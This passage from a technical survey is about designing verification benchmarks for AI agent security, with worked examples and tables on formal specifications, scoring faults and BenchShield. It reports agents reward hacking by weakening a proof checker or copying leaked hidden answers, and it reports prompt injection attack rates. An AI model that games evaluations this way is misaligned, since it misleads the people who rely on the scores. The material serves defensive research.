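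The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, in which every instance was a violation. A team that knew this could set its tool never to answer "holds" on those files, which would hide the tool's unsoundness without fixing it. A benchmark with hidden faults works better if it also includes correct systems that look the same from outside.

Such faults are easier to create in a harness than in a neural network, because a programmer can write them directly. The mail harness that mishandles its twenty-first approval would be a suitable item. The suite would also need a harness with the same 20-entry list but no fault, so that the presence of the list alone doesn't reveal the fault.

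The drawback of hidden tests is that outsiders cannot check their labels. SV-COMP's teams find wrong labels because they can see every task, but a hidden test loses much of its value once people have seen it. A suite could publish most of its items and keep the rest hidden for one round, then retire and publish those too.

### Cryptographic protocols with known attacks

Security researchers have collected faulty designs for decades. In 1997, John Clark and Jeremy Jacob published a survey of authentication protocols, the short message exchanges computers use to establish each other's identity, and included the attacks known at the time. Developers of new verification tools could then test whether their tools rediscovered those attacks.

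The most famous example is the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol of 1978. Gavin Lowe published an attack on it in 1995, in which a dishonest participant waits for Alice to contact him and then uses her messages to impersonate her to Bob. Needham and Schroeder had not considered an attacker who was also a legitimate participant. The expected verdict for their protocol is therefore "violated" only if the benchmark item allows a dishonest insider. An item about a mail assistant must also specify the attacker's role, for example whether the attacker can only send mail or can also be an employee.

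AVISPA, a European research project of the early 2000s, came closer to a real benchmark. It gave researchers a common language for describing protocols, connected that language to four analysis tools, and assembled a library of protocols used or planned for use on the Internet. Most protocols in the Clark–Jacob collection have only a few messages, and many were no longer much of a challenge for the improved tools.

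Much of this work assumed the same attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in the early 1980s. It can read, block and forge any message on the network but cannot break the encryption. Sharing an attacker made the results much easier to compare, because groups with different tools were at least answering similar questions. Agent research has no standard attacker, and the catalogues by Allegrini and colleagues and by Zheng and Zhang assume very different ones. The unrestricted chooser could be the standard attacker in an agent suite, since it can make any tool call but cannot alter the harness.

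### Information-flow suites and their wrong answers

DroidBench is a set of small Android apps for testing *taint analysis*, which marks secret data and follows it through a program to see whether it can leak. Its creators published it in 2014 with their own analysis tool, FlowDroid. The apps were documented and sorted by the kind of analysis problem they posed, and each came with an expected answer, so other developers could use them right away. Eric Bodden reported in *Time for new challenges* (2015) that groups all over the world had done so. Many tools were already getting very good results, and the creators released a second version with new apps.

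A high score on DroidBench did not guarantee that an Android taint analysis tool worked as well in practice. Felix Pauck, Eric Bodden and Heike Wehrheim built the ReproDroid framework to compare six of these tools under equal conditions. In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (2018), they called the results largely positive but found that four of the six lacked some of the features or accuracy their developers had promised. *Analyzing Android Taint Analysis Tools* (2021) adds that artificial test cases like DroidBench's make it hard to predict how a tool will perform on real apps.

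Often nobody has established which data flows a real app contains. Luo, Pauck and colleagues (2021) found in *TaintBench* that evaluations on real apps rarely documented the right answers, and they proposed criteria for building suites from such apps. Anyone building an agent suite will have to make the same choice between small harnesses with reliable labels and commercial harnesses that nobody fully understands.

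Older benchmarks were also poorly maintained. According to a 2019 poster promoting ReproDroid at the programming conference ECOOP, most Android benchmarks lacked precise answers and had never been updated. ReproDroid was meant to make benchmarks more reliable, but its own versions of DroidBench also contained errors. The ReproDroid website lists four wrong labels. Three marked a leak in code that can never run, so a tool that correctly reported no leak would have lost points. The fourth marked a real leak as harmless. A text-matching mistake also mixed two categories in the published results. The site's public list of corrections is as worth copying as the framework.

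A deeper source of disagreement is that two people can define "leak" differently. IFSpec, a suite of Java and Android programs that Hamann, Herda and colleagues present in *A Uniform Information-Flow Security Benchmark Suite for Source Code and Bytecode*, addresses this by giving each program a formal policy, an expected answer, and a record of which of four formal definitions of security the answer refers to. One of these definitions is termination-insensitive, like the guarantee in *The LLMbda Calculus*. An item can also include a *faithfulness argument*, a short explanation of why the formal policy captures the requirement that people had in mind.

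More than 20 researchers contributed the 80 core programs. Most of them did not develop analysis tools, so they had little reason to choose cases that suited a particular tool. Hamann and colleagues added 152 programs from an older suite, SecuriBench Micro, and had to change seven of the expected answers. The older suite's author had written it to test for weaknesses in web applications, while the new team was asking about information flow, so the original answers weren't necessarily mistakes.

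The team ran four tools on these 232 programs:

| Tool | Programs without a clear result | Share of leaks reported | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 109 | 100% | 67.7% |
| Joana | 0 | 94.6% | 73.5% |
| JoDroid | 3 | 93.9% | 72.3% |
| KeY | 208 | 100% | 65.9% |

Hamann and colleagues counted every unclear result as a report of a leak. This is cautious, but it makes the percentages misleading. KeY gave a clear answer for only 24 programs and still has a perfect score in the third column. A tool that always reported a leak would also get 100% there, and about 63% in the last column. Hamann and colleagues publish the number of unclear results, so readers can see this, but SV-COMP avoids the problem by giving "unknown" a separate score of zero.

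### C programs and agents

The entrants in SV-COMP are given the same programs, so they mostly verify the same thing. Their interpretations of a program can still differ, because Beyer and Strejček say that a clear formal semantics, an exact definition of what every statement does, is "painfully missing" for C and Java. This is one reason the competition added 254 tasks written in SV-LIB, which has an exactly defined semantics.

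Agent systems leave many more modeling choices open than older benchmarks do. Whether the mail assistant leaks a price can depend on the harness code, the mail server, the employee's habits and features of other companies' products. If one group includes link previews in its formal model and another leaves them out, they could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake in its proof.

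A suite could remove this disagreement by supplying a formal model with each item. The verdict would then be as definite as in SV-COMP, and witnesses and scores would work in much the same way. But the scores would not reflect how well a tool derives formal models from real code, and the proofs might be about a model that fits no actual product.

The other option is to supply the harness code with a simulated environment, so that the program is the common reference. This is closer to SV-COMP and makes counterexamples easy to replay, but it requires verifiers that support the languages used for harnesses. A simulated chat service also has to behave like the real one, which can change with its next release. An item about a mail assistant and a chat service would therefore need a version number for both, whereas a C program from 2012 still has the same verdict.

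## How benchmark items and scores are validated

Every part of a benchmark item can look right even when the specification expresses the wrong rule. Suppose a designer translates the mail assistant's approval rule as □(send ∧ C → A) and publishes "holds" as the expected verdict. The faulty harness satisfies this formula even though it reuses approvals, so every sound verifier will return the expected verdict and nobody will notice the mistake.

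### Well-formed specifications with the wrong meaning

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from automated planning. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked language models to translate English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language in which a file lists the objects, the initial facts and the facts that must be true at the end. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the problem described in English. For example, if the English describes a tower of three blocks and the file mentions only the top two, a planning program will still find a plan, but for a two-block tower.

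Counting such errors requires a test of meaning, because different files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues built a test that turns each file into a graph of objects and facts. It adds any goal fact that the file omits but that must be true in every goal state a plan could reach. It then checks whether the objects can be matched one to one so that the two graphs are identical. They proved that the test accepts two files exactly when they describe the same planning problem, and made it efficient for three kinds of problem, including stacking blocks.

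The 2024 figure is out of date because current language models do much better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems at a time. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93% of them, or 98% when the prompt included a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right either way. The models could revise their files after feedback from automatic checks, but their first attempts were right in 93% to 98% of cases. These results still call for some caution because the sample is small, the benchmark's English is close to the wording of the files, and newer models may have trained on the benchmark, which has been public since 2024.

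Rosa and colleagues also tested planning problems that involve time and quantities, where the results are less clear. Nearly all of the files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 produced passed the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file exactly. Exact matching can reject a file that differs only in form, and Planetarium's test of meaning does not cover these problems, so nobody knows how many of the mismatches are real errors.

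Language models can sometimes translate informal English into formal goals accurately. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in their own words, and each model translated more than 92% correctly. The three researchers work for Filuta AI, a planning company, and the test covers one narrow domain. On open-ended tasks, Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10%.

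Translating a whole system into a formal specification is harder than translating a goal. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight language models on writing complete TLA+ files from English comments. At best, 26.6% of the files were well formed, and 8.6% passed the model checker TLC. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures probably understate what language models can do now. No file passed TLC with three of the four kinds of prompt, partly because of missing modules and clashes between working directories. Passing TLC also doesn't show that a file describes the right system.

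Even a low error rate adds up over a whole policy. If a language model translates each rule correctly with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, it gets all 42 enforceable rules of the τ²-Bench airline policy right only about 12% of the time.

A wrong specification can also be too strict. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives the example of a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. A language model wrote a well-formed specification for it, but the specification requires every occurrence of the returned string to come no later than any other string of that length. For the list "a", "a", the second occurrence comes after the first, so the requirement fails whatever the function does. No proof tool can verify a correct function against this specification, and a benchmark that used it would label correct code as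 faulty.

Items with deliberate errors need extra care. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that translates English statements about programs into formal ones by generating several candidates and choosing among them. It succeeded on 89.7% of its main dataset with one language model and 75.7% with another. It did worse when the English statement was wrong, apparently because language models tend to write statements that look valid. A designer who asks for a faulty approval rule could therefore get a corrected one without noticing.

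Some benchmark items are faulty because their English is unclear. *LTLGuard* (2026), which presents a translator from English to temporal logic, quotes this requirement from an existing benchmark: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The paper reports that the meaning was unclear even with the reference formula.

### MANTRA: comparing two descriptions of the same rules

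Planetarium's test needs a reference answer that is already correct, which a new benchmark item does not have. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, replace it with two descriptions of the same rules and look for disagreements between them. Their system turns a written manual and a list of tools into tasks for agents:

1. It samples related passages from the manual. A language model writes a concrete task for them, such as ordering a particular monitor for a particular employee, and fixes the relevant facts, such as whether the monitor is in stock.
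2. The language model writes *checks* for the task, which state which tool calls the trace must or must not contain and in what order.
3. Separately, the language model writes a formal model of the same passages. It states when each tool may run and what the tool changes.
4. The SMT solver Z3 searches for a trace of up to 16 calls that satisfies the checks but uses a tool when the formal model forbids it.
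5. If Z3 finds one, the language model judges which description is wrong and picks a repair from a fixed set of edits. Ordinary software applies the edit, and the search starts again.
6. A second search looks for checks that are too strict.

If c₁ to cₙ are the checks and W is the formal model, the second search takes each check cⱼ in turn and asks whether this formula has a solution:

W ∧ (all checks except cⱼ) ∧ ¬cⱼ

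A solution is a trace that the formal model allows and only the check cⱼ rejects. The language model then decides whether to delete cⱼ. The solution is little help with this decision, because the formal model describes what is permitted rather than what the task requires. A check that requires a necessary call can therefore become a candidate for deletion just because the formal model allows the agent to omit that call.

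In one example, a company's manual requires a stock check before anyone assigns a warehouse worker to fetch an item. The first version of the checks required both calls but did not specify their order. The formal model allowed the assignment only after a stock check. Z3 returned a trace with the assignment before the stock check, and the language model added the missing order to the checks.

The repair is weaker than it looks because the published formula requires only that at least one stock check comes before at least one assignment. An agent that assigned a worker, checked the stock and then assigned a worker again would satisfy the formula, though a separate test might exclude that trace. A further search should catch this, since the formal model forbids the first assignment.

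Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for every step that needed a language model and allowed up to five rounds of repair. The finished suite has 285 tasks in six domains:

| Domain | Words in the manual | Tools | Tasks generated | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations (invented manual) | 566 | 20 | 166 | 63 (38%) |
| Video game guide | 1,338 | 23 | 162 | 47 (29%) |
| Airline cabin safety | 16,644 | 148 | 164 | 43 (26%) |
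| Shop, from τ²-Bench | 1,158 | 16 | 75 | 44 (59%) |
| Airline, from τ²-Bench | 1,313 | 14 | 80 | 57 (71%) |
| Telecoms, from τ²-Bench | 3,715 | 13 | 56 | 31 (55%) |

Of the 703 tasks generated, 297 passed the automatic validation. Anand and colleagues read all 297 and removed 12, in some cases because a check required an exact string when other wordings were also acceptable. They did not review the tasks that failed. Some of those tasks probably come from passages that are hard to formalize, so the suite may underrepresent the rules that most need careful translation.

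The method cannot detect a misreading shared by the checks and the formal model. For example, the mail assistant must get separate approval for each mail. If the language model left this requirement out of both, both would accept the trace "read file, ask, send, send". Z3 would find no disagreement, and the faulty item would pass.

Anand and colleagues report finding no shared misreadings in the 297 tasks. This is encouraging, but they reviewed their own system's output and don't report how often two reviewers agreed. The same language model wrote both descriptions and judged the conflicts. Having a different language model or a person write one description would make shared errors less likely, though an ambiguous sentence could still mislead both writers.

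### Other checks on an item

Several older checks expose errors that a comparison of two descriptions can miss. The mail assistant shows what each is good for:

| Error in the item | Example | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is too weak | It accepts an old approval for a new mail | Seeded faults |
| The specification never applies | In the formal model, the assistant can never open a confidential file | Test for trivial satisfaction |
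| The specification is too strict | It demands approval even if the assistant has read nothing confidential | Traces that people have labelled "allowed" |
| The English has two readings | It is unclear whether an approval counts if it came before the file was opened | Independent reviewers |
| The verifier has a bug | It returns "holds" for the faulty harness | A second verifier |
| The formal model differs from the program | The real harness cancels approvals, but the formal model does not | Replay of the counterexample |

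**Seeded faults.** A tester makes one small change to a correct harness, such as deleting the line that sets A to false, and runs the verifier again. The verdict should change to "violated". With the mistranslated formula □(send ∧ C → A), the verdict stays at "holds", so the tester knows that either the specification or the verifier did not detect the fault. The bugs that DeepMind reintroduced into Signal's code served the same purpose.

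Yin and colleagues applied this idea, known as mutation testing, to the programs that score agents. They altered one condition in a scoring program and required at least one test case to receive a different result. If none did, the test cases were not checking that condition. The method has two limits. Some changes, such as setting a condition to false when it is already false, do not affect the program's behaviour, so somebody has to recognize and discard them. The deliberate faults also tend to resemble mistakes the designer has already thought of.

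**Trivial satisfaction.** The formula □(send ∧ C → U) is true of any assistant that can never send a mail after reading a confidential file. To rule this out, a tester can ask the verifier to prove

□¬(send ∧ C)

and expect the verdict "violated". The counterexample is then a run in which the approval rule applies. For the repaired harness it would be "read file, ask, accept, send", which also confirms that approved mail can go out.

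MANTRA's language for checks makes this distinction explicit. *After(A, B)* means that if call A happens, it must come after call B, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Follows(A, B)* requires both calls to happen in that order. A designer who confuses the two will write a check that either passes an idle agent or requires an unnecessary call.

**Expert review.** Reviewers who read a formula next to its English translation may simply nod it through. They could instead label short traces as allowed or forbidden, without seeing the formula or one another's answers. Organizers can then calculate Cohen's kappa from the answers:

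κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Low agreement on the trace "ask, accept, read file, send" would show that the English rule doesn't settle whether an early approval counts. High agreement is weaker evidence, because colleagues may share an assumption that the company would reject.

A language model is not yet an adequate substitute for these reviewers. Rosa and colleagues manually examined 24 translations that a language model had already judged for faithfulness. The model had wrongly accepted three of the 12 translations it judged faithful and wrongly rejected eight of the other 12. It agreed with the human judgment in 13 of 24 cases, a kappa of about 0.08, which is hardly better than chance. The sample is small, and the main experiments used the modest GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so stronger models may do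 better.

Running a second verifier on the same item can expose a bug in the first verifier or in the program that translates the item into the first verifier's input language. This check is weaker if both verifiers rely on the same solver, as with SV-COMP's witness validators. It also cannot detect a rule that was mistranslated into a formula, because both verifiers receive the same formula.

A counterexample may be correct for the formal model but impossible in the real system. *CryptoFormalEval* (Curaba, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which AI agents look for attacks on cryptographic protocols, was designed to catch such cases. An agent translates a protocol into the language of Tamarin, a verification tool, and uses Tamarin to find an attack. A separate program was meant to replay the attack on the original protocol and check that each participant could produce the messages,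 that the steps match the protocol, and that the result violates the stated security property. An attack that exists only because of a translation error would fail this test. The program was unfinished when the benchmark was published, so people judged the results by hand.

Replay works only for "violated" verdicts, because a "holds" verdict comes with no counterexample. For "holds" items, a tester can record runs of the real harness and check whether the formal model allows each one. If the model forbids a recorded run, the proof does not cover everything the harness does. This check would catch the connection that drops while the mail assistant waits for a receipt, but only if it dropped during a test.

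### Errors in the programs that score agents

A suite that measures the safe success rate also needs programs that decide whether an agent completed each task. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and dropped 45 because of confirmed scoring faults. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the scoring program counted skipped tests as passed. Of the other eight, five tool-call tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules for default values, and three programming tasks had errors in how the scoring program read test results.

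For the 222 tasks that remained, they built 4,993 test cases:

| Test case | Number | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 222 | Accept |
| Valid variation on it | 1,344 | Accept |
| Ordinary error | 2,629 | Reject |
| Attack on the scoring program | 798 | Reject |

They labelled each case before running any scoring program. When a program's result differed from a label, they compared both with the task's requirements. They also checked that the test cases would expose three useless scoring programs: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. The third is easy to overlook. For example, a scoring program for the mail assistant that required the calls "read file, ask, send" would fail an assistant that sensibly read the supplier's message first.

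Language models often write scoring programs of this third kind, or worse. The best of the 19 models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. For one banking task, its program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query. The model had tested the program, but with a solution that left out the same query. As in the similar case of the shared misreading in MANTRA, the test and the program came from the same misunderstanding of the task.

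The results also depended on what the program had to judge. On average, the models' programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they only had to check tool calls, but 27.7% when they had to judge an agent's interactions with its environment or the resulting state. A program that rejects most solutions can appear secure because it rejects attacks too. On these harder tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the attacks but only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

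Overly strict checks could affect suites like MANTRA as well. When Anand and colleagues ran six language models on their tasks, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a tool call that the agent never made. The agents may have skipped necessary steps, or the checks may have required calls that the tasks did not need. Running several valid solutions through each check, as Yin and colleagues do, would help distinguish agent errors from faulty checks.

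### Protecting the score from the agent

A correct scoring program can still give a misleading score if an agent engages in *reward hacking*, which means raising its score without doing the intended task. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 that both received full marks. In one, an agent submitted a mathematical proof together with a change that weakened the proof checker. In the other, an agent copied the hidden answers from a public repository. Both tasks ran their scoring in a separate environment, but this did not prevent the reward hacking.

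BenchShield applies formal verification to the evaluation itself. Its TLA+ model covers a run from the agent's first observation to the published score. Six invariants limit how the agent may influence the result, for example by hiding the answers from it and requiring the score to come from the authorized submission. TLC checks that the invariants hold when all protections are on, that they are not trivially satisfied, and that switching off a protection produces a counterexample. A mail harness would need the same tests for triviality and seeded faults.

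The system then works in two stages. Before a run, it examines the benchmark's files and settings for paths by which an agent could affect its own score. During the run, it records events from outside the agent's environment and assigns one of four results:

- *Checked*, if the run stayed within the rules.
- *Vector exposed*, if the task left a weakness open.
- *Agent violation*, if the agent used a forbidden path.
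- *Inconclusive*, if the evidence is insufficient.

The distinction between the second and third results matters because some agents run on weak benchmarks without exploiting the weakness. In the task with the leaked answers, one agent solved the problem from the permitted data and received the same score as the agent that copied the answers.

To evaluate BenchShield, people examined 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public ones. Using only the benchmark files, BenchShield found 77% to 100% of the known attack paths, depending on the benchmark, while an earlier tool, BenchJack, found 23% to 94%. BenchShield classified runs with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector given only the agent's transcript. Reward hacking occurred in 69% of the examined runs, but this is a poor estimate of how common it is because the collection includes attacks that researchers deliberately provoked.

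Zheng, Di and colleagues also tested six standard ways of isolating the scoring. A separate scoring environment removed most of the exposure covered by four of the invariants. None of the six stopped scoring programs from awarding marks after an error, the kind of fault that Yin and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench, where skipped tests counted as passes. They also did not help when the scoring rule failed to capture the task. BenchShield treats this problem as a seventh condition, which its formal model records but cannot enforce, so people or language models have to judge it.

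Verification tools that contain AI agents create the same risk. An agent that writes proofs could search for the expected verdicts, weaken the specification or alter the proof checker's settings. A suite should therefore use its own copy of each specification and its own checker settings, so that a submission can contain only a verdict and a witness.

### Leaked answers, held-out items and versions

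EVMbench is a benchmark for AI agents that look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits blockchain software, found that information about the vulnerabilities in the benchmark had leaked into the language models' training data, and that at least four of the listed vulnerabilities were invalid.

A leak lets a language model score points by naming a flaw it has read about, without analysing the code. If a benchmark includes an invalid vulnerability, an agent scores points for a false alarm and is penalized for correctly finding nothing there. The two errors are especially misleading together, since a model that has memorized the published answers will also reproduce the wrong ones and receive credit for them.

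A leaked answer does not affect the output of a conventional model checker directly, though its developers may tune it to familiar items. A tool built around a language model, however, may output a memorized verdict. Requiring a witness makes this harder, unless the witnesses have also been published.

Curaba and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by creating new items. GPT-4 drafted unfamiliar protocols, and people selected and checked 15 flawed ones. The team published half the dataset and offered all of it only to verified research groups. A gap between scores on the two halves could suggest memorization, but with so few protocols it could also be chance. Because every protocol is flawed, the dataset also shares SoundnessBench's weakness.

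A designer can also test for memorization by changing an item without changing its difficulty, for example by renaming the mail assistant's tools and replacing the price list with a personnel file. A verifier that analysed the original harness should do equally well on the altered one. The designer could also repair the fault and leave the rest of the text almost unchanged. A verifier that had memorized the old verdict would still return "violated".

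Corrections also change what a score means. If a suite drops 45 faulty tasks, as Yin and colleagues did, a tool's percentage can rise without any improvement in the tool. Such corrections may come years after publication, as DroidBench's wrong labels show. Yin and colleagues link every recorded decision to the exact contents of the test case and the version of the scoring program. With such records, organizers can tell which old results a correction affects and recalculate them, instead of comparing scores based on different sets of items.

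## What a suite would contain, with one item worked through

No group has published a verification suite for agent security, so any design for one must be inferred from existing competitions, protocol studies and agent experiments. Dantas and colleagues outline a suite with task environments that have known safe and unsafe plans, a library of formal specifications for each task, and standard measures, but they do not say what a single item should contain. Past disputes over verdicts help answer that question, because several arose from something the task description had left out.

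### The parts of an item

| Part | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The rule in plain English, with answers for doubtful cases | Nobody can tell whether the formula matches the company's intention |
| System description | A formal model, the harness code, or both | Groups verify different systems |
| Specification | The rule in a formal language | Groups prove different rules |
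| Attacker | What the attacker controls and can do | A design that resists outsiders may fail against an insider |
| Environment | Facts about people and other software that a proof may rely on | A link preview that nobody mentioned leaks the data |
| Expected verdict | "Holds" or "violated", with any limit on the length of runs | A search of short runs passes for a full proof |
| Witness | A trace or an invariant that a second program can check | A lucky guess scores as well as an analysis |
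| Provenance | The source of every rule, step and assumption, with version numbers | A breach of a standard looks the same as a breach of the designer's own wishes |

Designers tend to neglect provenance. Zheng and Zhang trace every step and invariant in their formal models to a clause in the protocol's documents, an assumption about the environment, a stated attacker capability, or one of their own 11 principles. For MCP, they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents. They also label each property by whether the documents require it, recommend it or never mention it, and they use a further label for whole layers that a protocol leaves underspecified.

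The label can change how readers interpret a result. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean before the call runs. The paper's policies for τ²-Bench contain 45 rules, two of which are stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Those two rules alone stopped 164 calls. Without a label showing where the rules came from, a reader would count all 164 as breaches of the benchmark's policy.

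The theorem in the same work guarantees that the agent cannot cause a change that the policy forbids, provided that the checker sees the database's true state and every consequential tool call passes through the checker. Both conditions belong under "environment", because a verifier needs them in writing.

An item that runs a live agent also needs starting data. Anand and colleagues separate the facts an agent can look up through its tools from those it cannot, and put the second group in the prompt. Otherwise an agent could fail a task because it had no way to get the information it needed.

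### The spread of items

Six families of properties would cover most of the rules and failures in the existing literature:

| Family | Example for the mail assistant | Form of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | Each outside mail needs its own approval | One trace |
| Least privilege | A summary uses only the tool that reads mail | One trace |
| Delegation | A calendar agent gets no permission that the assistant lacks | One trace covering both agents |
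| Credentials | The assistant uses only supplier numbers that the company issued | One trace and the list of real numbers |
| Information flow | A secret price never affects what a stranger sees | Two traces |
| Changing tools | Each tool still has the definition that the employee approved | One trace |

Each of the six families needs items with one agent and with several, items that give the system as a formal model and as code, and items where the property holds and where it fails. That makes 48 combinations, or 44 after removing delegation with a single agent. Ten items for each combination would give a suite of 440.

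This is small compared with existing collections of verified code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists DafnyBench, with 782 programs, and a newer benchmark with more than 12,000 problems in three verification languages. A designer could take the ordinary parts of a harness, such as lists and parsers, from these collections, but would probably have to write the permission checks.

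Items with several agents will be harder for verifiers, partly because they have more states. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking a property in a branching-time logic takes polynomial time for one agent, but for several it is PSPACE-complete in the size of the separate agents, which means no efficient algorithm is known. Some questions about which outcomes a group of agents can force are undecidable if the agents remember everything but cannot see one another's state, which is the realistic case for language models. A designer can still include a particular system if somebody has proved its answer by hand.

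### The mail assistant as an item

The item uses a slightly looser rule than the earlier one. Once the assistant has read both a mail from outside and a confidential file, it needs an unused approval for every mail it sends outside. The employee no longer has to approve mails when no stranger's text could have influenced the assistant.

The requirement has to cover a few unclear cases. An approval counts even if the employee gave it before the assistant read anything. Two approvals in a row count as one. Every outside mail uses up the approval, even if that mail did not need one. The approval is not tied to a particular text.

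Three true-or-false facts describe the state, which makes eight possible states. M is true once the assistant has read mail from outside, C is true once it has read a confidential file, and U is true while an unused approval is pending. All three start out false.

| Tool call | Change |
|---|---|
| Read mail | M becomes true |
| Read file | C becomes true |
| Ask for approval | U becomes true if the employee accepts |
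| Send mail outside | U becomes false |

The attacker controls the language model completely and can make any tool call in any order, but cannot alter the harness or answer for the employee. The environment assumptions are that data leaves only through the send tool and that the employee may accept or decline any request. The specification is

□(send ∧ M ∧ C → U)

The *unguarded harness* lets every call through. Eight states and four calls give 32 combinations, and the only one that breaks the rule is sending when M and C are true and U is false. The assistant can reach this combination in three steps, by reading an email, reading a file and then sending, so the expected verdict is "violated".

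The *guarded harness* blocks exactly that combination and allows the other 31, so the expected verdict is "holds". The proof is almost trivial because the guard tests the same facts as the rule, but the suite needs this case to catch verifiers that raise false alarms.

The *stale-approval harness* is the faulty design from the start, adapted to the new rule. It does not look at U. It keeps its own record, A, which becomes true when the employee accepts and never becomes false again, and it refuses a mail only if M and C are true and A is false. Four facts give 16 combinations, but A is always true when U is, which rules out four. The remaining 12 states are all reachable, and the shortest violation takes five steps:

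| Step | Tool call | M | C | U | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | Ask for approval, employee accepts | False | False | True | True |
| 2 | Send mail outside | False | False | False | True |
| 3 | Read mail | True | False | False | True |
| 4 | Read file | True | True | False | True |
| 5 | Send mail outside | True | True | False | True |

The guard allows the last email because A is still true, even though the first email used up the approval. The two reads could come anywhere before the last email, so there are 12 shortest counterexamples. The organizers should therefore replay whatever trace a verifier submits instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

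Reused approvals also occur outside invented examples. Sankar and colleagues list an approval that the agent has "already consumed" among the failures their checker stops, though they do not count such cases separately. In their system, a confirmation works once and only for the exact action the customer saw.

That requirement is stricter than the one in this item. Even the guarded harness would fail it, because its approvals are not tied to a particular text. The expected verdict therefore depends on both the harness and the requirement, and changing a single sentence of the requirement can reverse the verdict.

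### A harness that sends nothing

A *silent harness* that blocked every outside mail would satisfy the approval rule. To exclude it, the item needs a companion property: an approved mail must remain possible. In the branching notation, where E means that some continuation exists, the property is

AG EF (send ∧ M ∧ C ∧ U)

From every reachable state, some run must lead to an approved mail being sent after both kinds of reading. The weaker formula EF (send ∧ M ∧ C ∧ U) would accept a harness that let one approved mail through and then locked up forever.

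| Harness | Approval rule | Approved mail remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Violated | Holds |
| Guarded | Holds | Holds |
| Stale-approval | Violated | Holds |
| Silent | Holds | Violated |

Sankar and colleagues' results on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, show how large a loss can go unnoticed when a companion property is missing. They gave the agent permission to read data but not to change anything, and the policy worked as written. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Ordinary performance stayed the same in the telecoms tasks, which required no changes.

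A second version of the item could include code, such as the earlier three-line program that keeps an old approval when the connection drops. The expected verdict is "violated" if connections can drop and "holds" if the environment assumptions rule that out. Sankar and colleagues' checker avoids the problem by recording a permitted call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action while the outcome is unknown.

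### Scoring the three main verdicts

With SV-COMP's weights, the approval rule gives these scores for the first three harnesses:

| Verifier's behaviour | Unguarded | Guarded | Stale-approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | +1 | +2 | +1 | 4 |
| Always "holds" | −32 | +2 | −32 | −62 |
| Always "violated" | +1 | −16 | +1 | −14 |
| Always "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches four steps, then answers "holds" | +1 | +2 | −32 | −29 |

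The last row shows the most realistic mistake. The verifier finds the three-step violation, correctly passes the guarded harness and misses the violation at step five. It would have scored 1 if it had answered "unknown" whenever its search reached the limit. The stale-approval harness is therefore the most informative of the three, even though it is missing only one line.

### Comparing whole systems

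These scores compare verifiers. A company choosing between agents also needs to know how much work the agents get done. Dantas and colleagues propose three measures for this: coverage, safe success rate and overhead. They define coverage as the share of the deployment's safety rules that a system's specification language can express. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

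The company can discard every dominated system. It then sets a maximum delay L_max and a minimum coverage c_min, and chooses the system that solves

maximize SSR, subject to L ≤ L_max and coverage ≥ c_min

where SSR is the safe success rate and L is the delay that checking adds. No published study reports all three measures consistently, so the figures below are invented to show how the rule works:

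| System | Coverage | Safe success rate | Added delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 72% | 5 seconds |
| Q | 90% | 64% | 20 seconds |
| R | 85% | 60% | 25 seconds |
| S | 95% | 70% | 90 seconds |

Q dominates R, so no company should choose R on these figures. None of P, Q and S dominates another. A company that accepts 30 seconds of delay and wants at least 80% coverage should choose Q. S would be better if the company could wait two minutes, and P would be better if it needed only 50% coverage.

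Dantas and colleagues also offer a single index, which multiplies the safe success rate by (L_max/L)^α when a system exceeds the permitted delay. They call it uncalibrated, which matters because the score depends heavily on α. In the invented example, with a limit of 30 seconds, S scores 23% if α is 1, but if α is 0.05 it scores 66%, which would put it ahead of Q. The three separate numbers are more useful because a company can see what it is giving up.

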